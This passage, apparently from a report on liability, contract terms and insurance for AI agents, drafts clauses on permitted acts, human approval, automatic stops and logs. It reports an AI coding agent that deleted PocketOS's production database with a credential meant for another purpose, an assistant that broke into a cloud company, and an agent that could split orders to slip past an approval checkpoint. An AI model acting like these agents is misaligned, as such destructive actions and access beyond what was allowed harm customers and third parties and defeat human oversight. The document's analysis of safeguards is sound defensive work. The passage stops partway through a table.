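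The next morning, people arrived to collect cars from rental firms that had no record of their bookings. Crane spent the day helping the firms rebuild the bookings from payment records, calendars and emails. Railway then recovered the data, as Crane confirmed on 27 April in a post quoted by Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data*. The lasting loss was much smaller than it first appeared, but PocketOS and its customers had to do several days of emergency work. Crane contacted lawyers, but neither his account nor Railway's mentions compensation.

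PocketOS would probably have struggled to recover much from Anysphere. According to ConductAtlas, which summarises companies' terms, the Cursor terms that took effect in January 2026 made users solely responsible for evaluating and acting on generated code. Under wording like Anysphere's current terms, a user who had switched on automatic execution would also have accepted the risk of data loss. A team paying $500 a month could recover at most $3,000. Crane doesn't mention whether PocketOS had switched on automatic execution, and the company may have had different terms, since Anysphere has a separate *Master Services Agreement* for business customers.

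The claim against Railway looks more promising. Railway's *Enterprise Customer Agreement* (2026) makes customers responsible for their own backups, excludes loss of data and caps liability at a year's fees. But the exclusion and the cap don't apply if Railway was grossly negligent, so a customer in PocketOS's position would try to prove that it was. PocketOS may have been on Railway's ordinary terms instead.

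According to Railway's own account, Abdelwahab's *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, customers who deleted a volume through Railway's website had 48 hours to change their minds. Railway added the same delay for requests sent by a program only after the PocketOS deletion. It therefore already knew about the precaution and extended it within days, which suggests that the burden was small. This is good evidence of ordinary negligence. Gross negligence is harder to show, because Railway also kept separate disaster backups and recovered the data.

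Railway would also blame PocketOS for leaving a powerful credential in a file and keeping no recent backup of its own. Crane complains that Railway didn't warn users what the credential could do and offered no way to restrict it. Abdelwahab replies that narrower credentials existed, but concedes that the easiest way to create a credential on Railway's website gave it more access than the work required.

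PocketOS sold software to the rental firms, which probably had no contract with Anysphere, Railway or Anthropic. Any contractual claim they had was therefore likely to be against PocketOS, which could expect to recover very little from those three companies.

### When English law overrides a cap

A court won't always enforce a disclaimer. In the UK, the Unfair Contract Terms Act 1977 controls many terms between businesses. Nobody can exclude liability for death or personal injury caused by their negligence. A business can exclude or limit liability for other negligent loss only if the term is reasonable. The same test applies to liability for breach of contract when the customer signed the business's written standard terms.

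The business relying on the term must prove it was reasonable given what both sides knew or should have known when they made the contract. For a cap on liability, the court also considers what resources the business had to meet a larger claim and whether it could have insured against one.

Two cases about ordinary software illustrate the range. In *St Albans v International Computers* (1996), a council bought software to administer a local tax. An error overstated the local population, so the council set the tax too low and lost about £1.3 million. The contract capped the supplier's liability at £100,000. The courts held that the cap was unreasonable, partly because the supplier was a large company with £50 million of insurance. The loss and the cap are both close to the wholesaler's.

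In *Watford Electronics v Sanderson* (2001), however, the Court of Appeal upheld a cap equal to the price paid, about £105,000, against a claim of about £5.5 million. Two experienced businesses had negotiated the contract on equal terms, and the court thought they could judge its fairness better than the court could.

If English law applied, the wholesaler would do best if its supplier was large, well insured and unwilling to negotiate. It would do worse if the supplier was small or had offered a higher cap for a higher price, which the wholesaler turned down.

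The wholesaler could also use one of the Act's guidelines, on terms that remove liability unless the customer meets a condition. The court asks whether it was reasonable, at the time of the contract, to expect that the customer could practicably comply. (The guidelines formally apply to contracts for goods, but courts use them more widely.) A supplier that sells an AI agent to place 3,000 orders a day, then denies liability for any order that nobody reviewed, will find it hard to show that it was reasonable to expect the customer to be able to review them all.

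According to Bristows, "human oversight" terms still make sense for an AI agent that regularly hands work back to a person, but it is unclear how English courts would treat them if the agent worked without those checkpoints. Courts are reluctant to read a contract so that one side's main obligation becomes a "mere declaration of intent". If the supplier's main obligation is to provide software that buys stock, a term that frees the supplier from responsibility for all of the software's purchases comes fairly close to that.

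A very low cap is also risky for the supplier. If a court finds the cap unreasonable under the 1977 Act, the supplier loses its protection, and the court doesn't set a reasonable cap in its place. The wholesaler's supplier could therefore owe $1.35 million because it had insisted on a $120,000 cap.

British customers can't assume the Act will apply, though. Irish law governs Anthropic's contracts with UK businesses, and disputes go to arbitration in Dublin. The Act can override a choice of foreign law if one party imposed that choice mainly to evade the Act, but that would be hard to show against a company that contracts with its European customers through an Irish subsidiary.

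### Consumers and gross negligence

Consumers in the UK get more protection under the Consumer Rights Act 2015. A business can't exclude its duty to provide a service with reasonable care and skill, and an unfair term doesn't bind the consumer. A term is unfair if, contrary to good faith, it creates a significant imbalance between the two sides to the consumer's disadvantage.

Company Y told Alice that she remained responsible for whatever her assistant did. It seems fair to hold her to that for a class she asked it to book. A court would be much less likely to let Y use the same term to make her pay for the break-in at Z, which she had tried to prevent.

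How far a contract can exclude liability for gross negligence depends heavily on the jurisdiction. English law has no separate rule for it and applies the same reasonableness test. In New York, gross negligence overrides only some limits on liability, and investors who sued over Morgan Stanley's home loans could not use it to escape the limit in their contract. Californian law governs Anthropic's terms for most customers outside Europe. The state's Civil Code prevents a party from using a contract to exempt itself from responsibility for its own fraud or wilful injury. In *City of Santa Barbara v. Superior Court* (2007), the California Supreme Court also held that an agreement releasing a party from liability for future gross negligence is generally unenforceable.

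The missing exception in Anthropic's terms may therefore matter less than it appears. But the 2007 case concerned a girl who drowned at a city's summer camp, and a court might be more willing to enforce a cap between two businesses than a complete release signed by a parent.

### Google's argument that users can check

A supplier generally can't use its disclaimer against someone outside the contract, but it might still argue, using the reasoning behind its review clause, that people know AI makes mistakes and should check its output. Google tried a version of this argument in Munich in 2026 and lost.

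Google's AI Overviews are generated summaries shown with its search results. Some of them wrongly linked two publishers to scams and shady business practices, as The Decoder's *Landmark German ruling declares Google's AI Overviews are Google's own words* (2026) reports. On 28 May, Munich's regional court issued a preliminary injunction barring Google from repeating the claims, according to PPC Land's *Munich court holds Google liable for AI Overviews defamation*.

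Search engines in Germany have long had limited liability because they only point to other people's pages. The court thought AI Overviews were different because they produce "independent, new, and substantive statements", as quoted in The Next Web's *A German court says Google’s AI Overviews are Google’s own words*. Google argued that users could follow the links and knew not to trust AI blindly. The judges disagreed. According to the news report *German court holds Google liable for fake AI answers*, they found that an overview was a self-contained statement that readers could understand without the links, and that it gave no indication it might be unreliable.

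The ruling is a limited precedent. It concerns false statements about companies, it is an injunction rather than damages, and Google announced it would appeal, as Security Management reports. It also offers little guidance on a review clause between two businesses, because the wholesaler had agreed to check every order and the publishers had made no agreement at all.

The court's reasoning is more useful to someone in the grower's position than to a person reading a search summary, who can at least follow the links before believing it. The grower had no links and no sign that software had misread a price.

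## Drafting clauses that do not depend on a person approving each act

The food wholesaler promised to review every order but had no practical way to do so. Its next contract could instead depend on facts that a log can record, such as how much the AI agent spent, which tools it used and when it stopped. The sample clauses in this section use the wholesaler's figures, and a lawyer would have to adapt the clauses to the governing law and the rest of the agreement.

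### A schedule of permitted acts

> The AI agent may read stock and price data, and may order goods on List A from sellers on List B for up to $25,000 an order. It may do nothing else.

With a schedule like this, the parties can settle whether the AI agent exceeded its powers by checking the log against the schedule. The software needs to enforce the same limits, or the schedule will only help decide who pays after the agent exceeds them. IMDA's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026) advises organisations to block a tool instead of instructing the AI agent not to use it.

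In one of the framework's case studies, Dayos, a company that sells AI automation, scored its own IT requests on how bad an error would be, whether anyone could undo it, and whether a person could realistically review each step. Its AI agent handles 60% of requests, such as password resets, on its own. The agent needs an engineer's approval for another 30% and may not handle the remaining 10%, which includes security changes.

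Suppliers have little reason to object to a short list, since it narrows what they have to answer for. The deployer's own staff are more likely to resist and keep asking for exceptions, because they want the AI agent to save them time. As exceptions accumulate, the software permissions no longer match the schedule. A deployer can catch this by exporting the AI agent's permissions every month and checking for any that aren't on the list.

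A schedule does not stop the AI agent from doing permitted acts badly. All 900 wrong orders could have been for listed goods from listed sellers. A maximum price per item would help with tinned tomatoes, but fresh produce can double in price in a bad week. A maximum high enough to allow for that would also have let through orders at 75% over the market price.

### Approval for irreversible and high-value acts

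IMDA suggests reserving human approval for high-stakes acts, irreversible acts and unusual behaviour, such as choosing a delivery route twice as long as the median. For the wholesaler, that might become:

> 1. The AI agent shall not place an order above $10,000, or an order that the Customer cannot cancel, until a buyer approves it.
> 2. Each approval request shall show the goods, quantity, seller and total, and the last three prices on the Customer's own invoices.
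> 3. No buyer shall receive more than 30 requests an hour.
> 4. If no buyer answers within 30 minutes, the AI agent shall not place the order.
> 5. Approval does not release the Supplier from liability for an error that the request did not show.

The prices come from invoices so that the buyer doesn't have to rely on the AI agent's feed. At thirty requests an hour, the buyer has two minutes for each. When the act is technical, the reviewer may also need an explanation of it. Tencent's programming tool CodeBuddy, another of IMDA's case studies, explains complicated commands and their side effects in plain language before asking for approval.

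Treating silence as refusal follows IMDA's advice to deny an action by default when nobody can reach the human supervisor. The wholesaler will miss some lettuce orders as a result, but could reduce the number by naming a second buyer to receive unanswered requests. For a few acts, refusing is more dangerous than going ahead. If an AI agent asks to move stock out of a failing freezer and nobody answers, the contract should probably let it proceed.

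The supplier will object most strongly to the fifth sentence, because an approval by the customer's employee is one of its best defences. National Law Review's *Updating the Boilerplate and Post-Signature Governance* (2026) recommends that contracts state how a customer's right to make the final decision affects the supplier's liability. Bristows advises customers to refuse sole responsibility for oversight where that is inappropriate or technically impossible.

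Approval fails when reviewers stop reading what they approve. IMDA recommends tracking how often reviewers refuse or change an action, how quickly they answer, and whether anyone's decisions differ sharply from their colleagues'. These figures are easy to collect but ambiguous, so the deployer should also plant errors to see whether reviewers catch them. It should check for split orders too, because an AI agent that divides a $12,000 purchase into two of $6,000 can avoid the checkpoint even if nobody intended it to.

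### Aggregate limits and automatic stops

> 1. The Supplier shall run software, separate from the AI agent, that stops all orders when a night's spending exceeds the Customer's forecast by $50,000.
> 2. Only the Customer's finance manager may raise the limit or restart the AI agent.

Terminal 3, a Hong Kong data privacy company, uses a similar design for payroll, according to IMDA. Before each monthly run, the human resources director sets a ceiling equal to base salaries plus a margin, and secure hardware blocks any transfer that would exceed it. A ceiling is easier to set for payroll than for lettuce because a company knows its salary bill in advance.

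A common mistake is to limit individual amounts but not the total. Dakota, a payments firm, notes in its documentation that if each payee has a separate budget, adding a payee increases what the AI agent can spend overall. Its system therefore requires a ceiling on total spending before anyone can add a payee. If the wholesaler allowed $5,000 of overspending with each of 100 sellers, it would have authorised $500,000 of overspending in a night.

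The supplier may worry that customers will blame it for empty shelves after a false alarm, so the contract should provide that the supplier owes nothing when the stop works as the customer set it. The parties should also agree to test the stop once a month by lowering the limit and checking that no more orders go out. Such a test would have shown that Knight Capital's $2 million limit wasn't connected to anything.

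### Payment when a defined event happens

> An Event occurs when the AI agent places an order (a) that the schedule does not permit, or (b) after the automatic stop should have halted the agent. The Supplier shall pay the Customer's loss from each Event, whoever was at fault.

This is an event-based clause, under which a party pays when a defined event happens. The wholesaler would need only the log and its invoices to prove its claim, and the parties wouldn't need experts to argue about why a model misread a price feed. Hosting contracts already use this idea. The supplier gives a credit if the service is down for too long, usually without any argument about fault. Those credits are typically a fraction of the monthly fee, but this clause covers the actual loss.

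Suppliers can fairly object that they would pay for failures the customer caused. An exclusion for loss caused by the customer's bad forecast, or by the customer raising a limit, would meet most of this objection. It doesn't help a supplier when the underlying model is at fault, because the model's developer will probably still owe the supplier no more than a year's fees.

The clause fails if the parties leave an event out of the definitions. For example, an AI agent that placed no orders all night could cost the wholesaler a day's sales without causing a defined Event. The best way to find such gaps is to list every incident that cost more than, say, $5,000 and check which ones fit no definition.

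The parties could agree a fixed payment for each wrong order, such as $1,000, instead of calculating the loss each time. English courts won't enforce a payment for breach that is out of all proportion to the customer's legitimate interest in performance. If the average loss is $1,500, a payment of $1,000 looks enforceable, but one of $50,000 does not.

### Warranties measured by error rate

> No more than 20 orders in any hour, and no more than 0.5% of orders in any month, shall cost over 10% more than the next day's published market price.

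The hourly figure matters more than the monthly one. The AI agent places about 90,000 orders in a 30-day month, so a warranty of 99% accuracy would allow 900 wrong orders, the same number it placed on the bad night. Measuring errors by value wouldn't help, because that night's $1.35 million is only 0.75% of a month's spending. The 21st wrong order would breach the limit of 20 an hour, less than six minutes after the error began.

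According to Bristows, suppliers usually refuse to guarantee accuracy because the industry accepts that AI makes mistakes. National Law Review's advice to ask for a warranty of accurate outputs therefore seems optimistic. A maximum error rate is a more realistic request, since it allows for some errors. Bristows also suggests a trial phase with agreed success criteria, which would give both sides a figure to negotiate from. It further suggests a payment mechanism such as gainshare, in which the supplier earns part of the customer's savings.

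A supplier that measures its own error rate has an incentive to undercount errors. The customer can check by comparing a random sample of the reported figures with its invoices. The contract also needs a remedy, such as a right to suspend the AI agent without paying fees, because a claim for damages would still be subject to the liability cap.

### A period for reversing deals

The right to cancel has to come from the sellers, so it belongs in the wholesaler's purchase terms:

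> The Buyer may cancel any order placed by software, for a fee of 2%, until 12 hours have passed or the Seller dispatches the goods, whichever happens first.

Suppose staff found the error at 6 a.m., when sellers hadn't yet dispatched 600 of the 900 orders. Cancelling those 600 would cost $42,000 ($70 each) and avoid $900,000 of overpayment.

Sellers have good reason to resist a cheap right to cancel, because a buyer could order the same lettuce from three growers and drop two of them in the morning. A higher fee or a monthly limit on cancellations would discourage this, but sellers of perishable goods may still refuse. The right is also useless if nobody looks at the orders until it has expired. The log will show how long each order waited for its first review.

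### Logs and notice of model changes

> The Supplier shall record every tool call, its inputs, any approval and the model version. It shall keep these records for six years and give the Customer a copy within two working days of a request. If a record is missing, the parties shall presume that an Event occurred unless the Supplier proves otherwise.

The usual time limit for a contract claim in England is six years. The European Commission's *Model contractual clauses for the public procurement of High-Risk AI* (2025) require the supplier to keep the logs under its control until the agreement ends and then hand them over, with real-time access as an option. Suppliers may object to the storage costs, to revealing trade secrets and to collecting evidence against themselves. Logs can also be kept but be useless, so the customer could test them each quarter by asking for the records of ten random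 orders and having somebody reconstruct what happened.

> The Supplier shall give 30 days' notice before changing the model, its instructions or its tools. It shall let the Customer test the change on past orders and shall restore the previous version on request. It may install urgent security fixes at once, with notice within 24 hours.

National Law Review says customers should seek remedies such as restoration of an earlier model and a right to end the contract if the AI's performance drifts. The supplier may be unable to promise much about restoration, because the developer can retire the old version. The supplier should at least pass on any notice it receives. To detect unannounced changes, the customer can run the same 200 old orders through the AI agent every week and compare the results.

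### Indemnities and separate caps

> The Supplier shall indemnify the Customer against third-party claims arising from an Event, including any act of the AI agent that the schedule does not permit.

An indemnity should name the AI agent's acts because standard indemnities mostly cover intellectual property. National Law Review suggests that the customer ask for an indemnity against biased or inaccurate outputs. If the supplier refuses, it suggests that the customer use the refusal to bargain for better error detection or human review. The contract should also stop the customer from recovering the same money twice, such as the overpayment in the grower's claim.

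> The general liability cap does not apply to Events. A separate cap of ten times the annual fees payable applies to them.

Lawyers call this a supercap. National Law Review presents it as a middle ground but favors uncapped indemnities, so that the customer doesn't have to pay any part of an injured third party's claim above the cap. That is a fair argument about who should bear the loss. But an unlimited promise from a supplier with $6 million of revenue may be worth no more than a capped one, so the customer should read the supplier's accounts before paying extra for either.

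The terms a customer gets will depend largely on its bargaining power. Clifford Chance expects customers to get better terms when they spend substantial sums or buy a bespoke system, and warns that they may not be able to negotiate for off-the-shelf tools. It also expects suppliers to offer better terms as adoption grows, as they did with earlier online software.

### The wholesaler's clause, redrafted

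Using those definitions, the three sentences of the original specimen clause could become:

> 1. The Supplier shall pay the Customer for loss from each Event, *whether or not anyone was negligent*.
> 2. The Supplier's liability for Events shall not exceed $1.2 million a year. Its other liability shall not exceed $120,000 a year.
> 3. The Customer shall review *only the orders that the AI agent must send for approval*.
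> 4. The Supplier need not pay for loss that the Customer caused by supplying a wrong forecast, raising the limit, or restarting the AI agent without finding out why it stopped.

On a night like the one with the 900 wrong orders, the results would be:

| Contract and outcome | Total loss | Supplier pays | Wholesaler bears |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original clause, negligence not proved | $1,350,000 | $0 | $1,350,000 |
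| Original clause, negligence proved | $1,350,000 | $120,000 | $1,230,000 |
| Redrafted clause, stop works | $51,000 | $0 | $51,000 |
| Redrafted clause, stop fails | $1,350,000 | $1,200,000 | $150,000 |

If the stop works, no Event occurs and the wholesaler bears the $51,000 itself, like the excess on an insurance policy. This gives the wholesaler a reason to choose a sensible limit. If the stop fails, the 866 orders it should have prevented cost $1,299,000. That exceeds the new cap, so the supplier pays $1.2 million, or 89% of the whole loss.

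### What the supplier would charge

The supplier's price should depend mainly on how reliable the stop is. Suppose there is still a 2% chance of such a night each year, and the stop fails on one such night in ten. The supplier would expect to pay 2% × 10% × $1.2 million = $2,400 a year. Under the original clause, if customers could always prove negligence, it would have expected to pay 2% × $120,000, also $2,400. So on average the redraft would cost it only about $400 more per customer, which it would spend on running the limit.

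A supplier that doesn't trust its stop would assume it pays on every bad night. Its expected cost would then be $24,000 a year, and it would want to raise its price by at least $21,600, or 18%.

The supplier would want much more if one faulty update could disable the stop for all 50 customers at once. It could then owe $60 million, ten times its annual revenue. If setting aside that money cost 5% a year, the supplier would need $3 million a year, or $60,000 from each customer, which is half the current fee. It can reduce this risk by keeping the stop in separate code and never updating the stop on the same day as the AI agent.

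The parties could also cap the supplier's total liability to all its customers. With a shared cap of $6 million, the wholesaler would receive $1.2 million if it were the only customer affected, and $120,000 if all 50 were.

The wholesaler shouldn't pay $60,000 for the new terms. If it could prove negligence whenever the stop failed, the stop alone would cut the average loss it bears from $24,600 a year to about $3,400. Adding event-based payment and the higher cap would cut that to about $1,200. Those two terms would still be valuable to a business that couldn't survive losing $1.2 million in a night, but a wholesaler that can win only one concession should ask for the stop.

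### Signed spending mandates

Payment companies are building some of these devices into software. The Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) starts from the same problem as the wholesaler's contract, which is that existing payment systems assign liability on the assumption that a person is directly involved. Google developed the protocol and donated it to the FIDO Alliance, an industry standards group, in April 2026, according to *Google Donates Its Agentic Payments Protocol to the FIDO Alliance* (Nawrocki, 2026).

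AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* sets out how an AI agent can buy something while its user is away:

1. The user approves an "open mandate", a digitally signed record of what the AI agent may buy and spend, on a screen run by ordinary code.
2. The AI agent chooses a purchase and signs a "closed mandate" for it with its own digital key.
3. Ordinary code run by the seller and the payment companies checks that the purchase is within the user's limits.

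Under AP2's *Payment Mandate*, those limits can include permitted payees, a range for each payment, a total budget and a window of dates. AP2 is for shopping, but the wholesaler could use the same design. Each evening it would sign a mandate that listed its sellers, allowed up to $10,000 an order, set a total budget of $50,000 over the forecast and expired at dawn. The budget would have stopped the wrong orders, but only if somebody kept a running total, as AP2 requires. Farigate, a small vendor whose software checks AI agents' payments, says in its documentation that its product records these budgets but doesn't yet enforce them.

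A signed mandate is good evidence of what the user authorised, so it can help the seller against the user if the AI agent makes a foolish purchase within the mandate's limits. AP2 doesn't cover how disputes are resolved, so it doesn't settle who pays.

Few businesses seem to rely on the protocol yet. As of late July 2026, Lumar, a website analysis company, said it was in early pilots and knew of no verified production use by outside companies. The protocol also works only where both sides support it, as UCP's *AP2 Mandates* explains for one shopping standard.

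Kaushik, the FIDO Alliance's chief technology officer, describes a companion system from Mastercard and Google called Verifiable Intent, which lets banks and sellers independently check what a user approved. EMVCo, which sets technical standards for card payments, is developing its own shared record of what users approve, according to PYMNTS's *EMVCo Framework Targets Consumer Intent in Agentic Payments* (2026). PYMNTS found that 56% of consumers would let AI agents search for and compare products, but only 37% would let them authorise payments.

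### EU model clauses and Singapore's framework

The European Commission's model clauses are for public bodies that buy high-risk AI. The supplier must provide a stop button or something similar, test the system against thresholds set in advance, correct it if it stops complying, and accept an audit once a year. A substantial change after delivery requires a new assessment. The buyer sets the required accuracy in a separate annex.

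The clauses cover money in much less detail. The supplier's indemnity covers third-party claims over intellectual property, data protection and equivalent rights, so it wouldn't cover the grower's unpaid invoice. The clauses include no liability cap or event-based payment because they are a schedule to a larger agreement that the buyer has to write. In *No meaningful progress on EU model clauses for AI procurement*, Sanchez-Graells criticises the accompanying commentary for giving buyers little help with fitting the clauses into that agreement. The Commission offers the clauses as a working document without official status, and public bodies can choose whether to use them. The European Commission's *Updated EU AI model contractual clauses* explains that the Commission has also published a lighter version for other AI.

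Singapore's framework is guidance, according to MDDI's government announcement, *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI*. IMDA revised it in May 2026 after feedback from more than 60 companies. The framework's brief advice on contracts is that a deployer should clarify who is responsible for security, performance guarantees and data protection, and reconsider the deployment if gaps remain. Latham & Watkins' *Singapore AI Guidance* (2026) recommends that companies also allocate responsibility for unexpected actions, logging and audit rights. The case studies are useful evidence that businesses already use tiers and preset ceilings, but the companies describe their own systems, and the studies don't show what their suppliers agreed to pay.

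The most generous terms for customers are also the least established:

| Device | In the EU model clauses or AP2 | In guidance or legal advice |
|---|---|---|
| Permitted acts and total budgets | Yes, in AP2 | Yes |
| Human approval | A stop button and human oversight, but no approval deadline | IMDA covers what reviewers see and what happens if they don't answer |
| Error rates | Yes, with figures for the buyer to fill in | Yes |
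| Logs and model changes | Yes | Yes |
| Reversal period | No | An example from IMDA's working group |
| Indemnity for the AI agent's acts | No | National Law Review suggests one for biased or inaccurate outputs |
| Separate, higher cap | No | Yes |
| Event-based payment for actual loss | No | Only smaller remedies, such as service credits |

### People outside the contract

The redrafted clause binds only the supplier and the wholesaler, so it can't require the grower to accept a cancellation or to sue the supplier instead of the wholesaler. In England, the Contracts (Rights of Third Parties) Act 1999 lets two parties give someone else the right to enforce a term of their contract, but they can't impose a duty on that person or take away claims the person already has.

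The wholesaler can partly address this by making its own agreement with the grower. Its purchase terms could include a right to cancel and state the AI agent's spending limit. Stating the limit would weaken any later claim that a larger order was within the AI agent's apparent authority. A grower with plenty of lettuce and few customers might accept these terms. Without such an agreement, the wholesaler has to pay the grower whatever it owes and then claim on the supplier's indemnity. If the wholesaler goes bankrupt first, the indemnity may help the grower little.

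This approach doesn't help strangers like Z, the cloud company that Alice's assistant broke into. Blycha, Myint and colleagues (2026), in *Law at the Speed of AI*, argue that a deployer's own software limits control what an AI agent can reach but don't settle the legal authority under which it acts. They propose an independent registry that would tie each AI agent to a person or company, with software that would check the agent's acts against legal terms as they happen. Businesses could then admit only registered AI agents to their systems. The proposal, published in November 2026, is not yet established practice, and Blycha and colleagues list participants outside the framework among its limits. A registry might help Z find out whom to sue, but admitting only registered agents wouldn't by itself have kept out one that broke in.

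## Checking whether insurance covers an unreviewed act

Under the redrafted clause, the supplier could owe the food wholesaler $1.2 million after one bad night. A supplier with $6 million in annual revenue would probably need insurance to pay that, and the wholesaler might want a policy for its own share of the loss. But most business insurance predates AI agents, and much of the coverage depends on something a person did.

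The first check is whose loss it is. Liability insurance pays when somebody else claims against the policyholder, while first-party insurance pays for the policyholder's own losses. The wholesaler's $1.35 million overpayment is its own loss, so its liability policies won't cover it, however broad they are.

### Four policies and the people they presuppose

Professional liability insurance, also called errors and omissions or E&O, covers claims that a business did its work badly. Coverage usually requires a "wrongful act", which policies typically define as a negligent act, error or omission by an insured. The company itself is normally an insured, so an AI agent's involvement doesn't by itself rule out coverage. In *The New Liability Surface of AI Agents*, Li treats it as an E&O loss when an AI agent misreads a shared inbox and sends a binding settlement offer to the wrong claimant. A policy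 that covers any error in the company's services is safer for a deployer than one limited to negligent errors by its staff.

The supplier would rely on technology errors and omissions (E&O) insurance. According to the law firm Fenwick, this insurance could cover liability for software errors when policies didn't mention AI. However, many liability policies exclude liability that the policyholder has only because it agreed to it in a contract. The redrafted clause makes the supplier pay whether or not anyone was negligent, so its insurer might refuse to cover the payment that the wholesaler negotiated. The supplier should get the insurer's written agreement to the clause before signing it.

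Cyber insurance covers the policyholder's own costs and claims by others, but usually only after a security event such as unauthorised access. Claims Journal's *As AI Agents Go Rogue, Cyber Insurers Are Adapting Their Policies* (2026) points out that an AI agent can cause a loss through access a company deliberately gave it. The wholesaler's AI agent, for example, had permission to place orders. PocketOS has a better argument for coverage because the AI agent that deleted its database used a credential meant for another purpose.

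Coverage under some cyber and technology policies also depends on what a "user" did. If "user" means an employee or contractor, the policy may not cover a rogue AI agent's acts, according to *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, a report from the Washington think tank CSIS.

Crime insurance is designed to cover losses from theft and fraud, such as the $25 million that the engineering firm Arup lost after criminals impersonated its executives with AI. Policies generally define an employee as a human being, so if a forged invoice fools an AI agent instead of a clerk, the insurer may argue that no employee relied on a fraudulent instruction. The wholesaler would have trouble claiming even without that dispute, because nobody stole anything from it.

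General liability insurance covers bodily injury (such as Ben's scalds), damage to tangible property, and certain other wrongs, including defamation. The standard American form doesn't count electronic data as tangible property, so deleting a database isn't property damage.

| Policy | Words to check | Would it cover the wholesaler's $1.35 million? |
|---|---|---|
| Professional liability | "Wrongful act", "negligent", "insured person" | No, although the supplier's policy might cover a claim by the wholesaler |
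| Cyber | "Unauthorised access", "security event", "user" | Probably not, since the AI agent had permission to order |
| Crime | "Employee", "theft", "fraudulent instruction" | No, since there was no theft or fraud |
| General liability | "Accident", "tangible property" | No, since the loss is the wholesaler's own and purely financial |

So the wholesaler could have all four policies, none with an AI exclusion, and still recover nothing from its own insurers.

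### The AI exclusions

"Silent AI" is insurers' term for cover that exists only because a policy doesn't mention AI. *Arising Out of AI?* (Lyons, 2026) compares it to "silent cyber" twenty years ago, when insurers found that ordinary policies covered hacking losses they had never priced. They excluded those losses and then sold separate cyber policies.

The Insurance Services Office (ISO) drafts the forms on which most American general liability insurers base their policies. From 1 January 2026 it has offered three optional exclusions, whose wording PropertyCasualty360 (2025) reproduces:

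- CG 40 47 excludes bodily injury, property damage, and personal and advertising injury (which includes defamation).
- CG 40 48 excludes only personal and advertising injury.
- CG 35 08 excludes bodily injury and property damage under separate cover for products and completed work.

Each exclusion applies to harm "arising out of" generative AI. The Insurance Services Office's *Exclusion* (2025) defines generative AI as any "machine-based learning system or model that is trained on data" and can create content or responses, including code. An AI agent built on a large language model almost certainly fits this definition.

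The exclusions make no exception for work that a person approved. MoneyGeek's *Your Business Insurance May Have Dropped AI Coverage in January 2026* describes a hypothetical marketing shop that drafts an advertisement with AI and gets sued over a slogan. Under the exclusions' wording, it would not matter whether the owner had read the draft carefully before publishing it. The broker Gallagher's *What construction companies should know* warns that the exclusion may apply even if AI was only one of several causes.

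The insurer W.R. Berkley wrote a broader exclusion for professional liability, directors' liability and fiduciary policies. It applies to loss "based on, arising out of, or attributable to" the use of AI (quoted in Jones Day, 2026). CSIS adds that it extends to "any actual or alleged use", so a policyholder could lose its cover because a claimant wrongly blamed AI. Berkley's exclusion could affect the wholesaler's claim against its supplier much more than ISO's, which doesn't apply to purely financial loss.

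Filings are easier to count than the policies they affect. CSIS cites figures from The Information showing that state regulators had approved more than 80% of insurers' requests to exclude AI by April 2026. Rosanes reports in *The AI clause that may already be on your contractor client's policy* that an insurance marketplace found 4,078 state-level records of generative AI exclusions by 31 July, of which 2,369 were in force. One insurer can create dozens of records by filing in many states, and it can file an exclusion without using it. AIG, for example, secured the option but said it had no current plans to use it.

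In July, an executive at ISO's parent company who helped write the exclusions told Insurance Journal that he didn't know how many insurers were adopting them (*Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent*, 2026). A lawyer in the same article said there was no leading case on how courts would read the exclusions. Policyholders will presumably rely on the usual rule that courts read an ambiguous exclusion against the insurer.

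ISO confirmed the same month that it was drafting exclusions specifically for agentic AI. Cyber insurers have mostly chosen to clarify their existing wording, according to Claims Journal, but some are discussing an exclusion for an AI agent that works as designed and makes a costly decision. Saini (2026) reports in *Broad AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies Could Create Uncertainty, Marsh CEO Says* that John Doyle, chief executive of the broker Marsh, warned in October that a broad exclusion could create "real confusion and uncertainty". Marsh makes money by arranging cover, but his point is fair because so much ordinary business software now contains AI.

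### Policies written for AI failures

A few insurers sell cover that names AI as the risk. CSIS describes several:

| Insurer or seller | What triggers payment | Most it will pay |
|---|---|---|
| Munich Re's aiSure | The AI's measured performance falls below an agreed level | Varies by contract |
| Armilla | Underperformance, false outputs or regulatory violations | $25 million |
| Testudo | Somebody brings a legal claim during the policy period | Not published by CSIS |
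| Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC) | Depends on the policy | $50 million |

A performance trigger suits the wholesaler best because it doesn't require a careless person, a hacker or a lawsuit. But the buyer should ask for an hourly measure, as with an error-rate warranty, because a monthly one could miss the bad night entirely.

A policy from Cowbell, a cyber insurer, expressly treats the policyholder's own AI agent as a possible cause of loss. Cowbell's *The Sound Approach to AI Risk Insurance* gives the example of an agent that accidentally wipes a database. But the American version of the policy is for organisations with revenues of $250 million to $1 billion, and it pays up to $10 million (Cowbell, 2026). *Cowbell launches standalone AI agent liability policy for SMEs* (Rosanes, 2026) reports that the company launched a separate AI agent liability policy for smaller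 businesses in November. A business worried about its own database should check whether a liability policy covers its own losses as well as other people's.

AXA XL's 2024 addition to its cyber policy covers companies that develop or deploy their own generative AI models, but not those that use another company's service, so the wholesaler would probably not qualify.

Premiums for standalone policies run from a few hundred dollars to several hundred thousand dollars a year, according to PYMNTS's *Big Insurance Backs Away From AI Risk and Startups Rush In*. Sellers publicise their coverage limits much more than their claims records. Before paying, a buyer should ask how many claims the insurer has paid under the same policy wording, and for what kind of failure.

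Insurers' conditions vary too. Munich Re insured a mortgage-screening tool after evaluating it, and Beazley's underwriters ask structured questions about how a company governs its AI. The start-up Harbor wants to monitor every AI agent a customer runs, block bad actions before they happen and cover the remaining risk, according to Insurance Business' *AI exclusions are spreading. Harbor just raised $10 million* (2026). This design is more like an aggregate limit than a human checkpoint, and it gives the insurer a direct financial interest in whether the blocking works.

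### A thousand risks or one risk a thousand times

Machine speed worries insurers because a fault can repeat before anyone notices. Lyons gives the example of a miscalibrated AI vision system on a production line that passes a whole batch of defective goods, so the insurer gets thousands of identical claims instead of one. A fault can also affect many policyholders at once if they all use the same AI agent.

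Suppose an insurer covers 1,000 wholesalers, each with a 2% chance a year of losing $1.35 million. Its average cost is 1,000 × 2% × $1.35 million = $27 million a year, whether the wholesalers fail separately or together. Almost everything else is different:

| | 1,000 independent risks | 1,000 copies that fail together |
|---|---|---|
| Average yearly claims | $27 million | $27 million |
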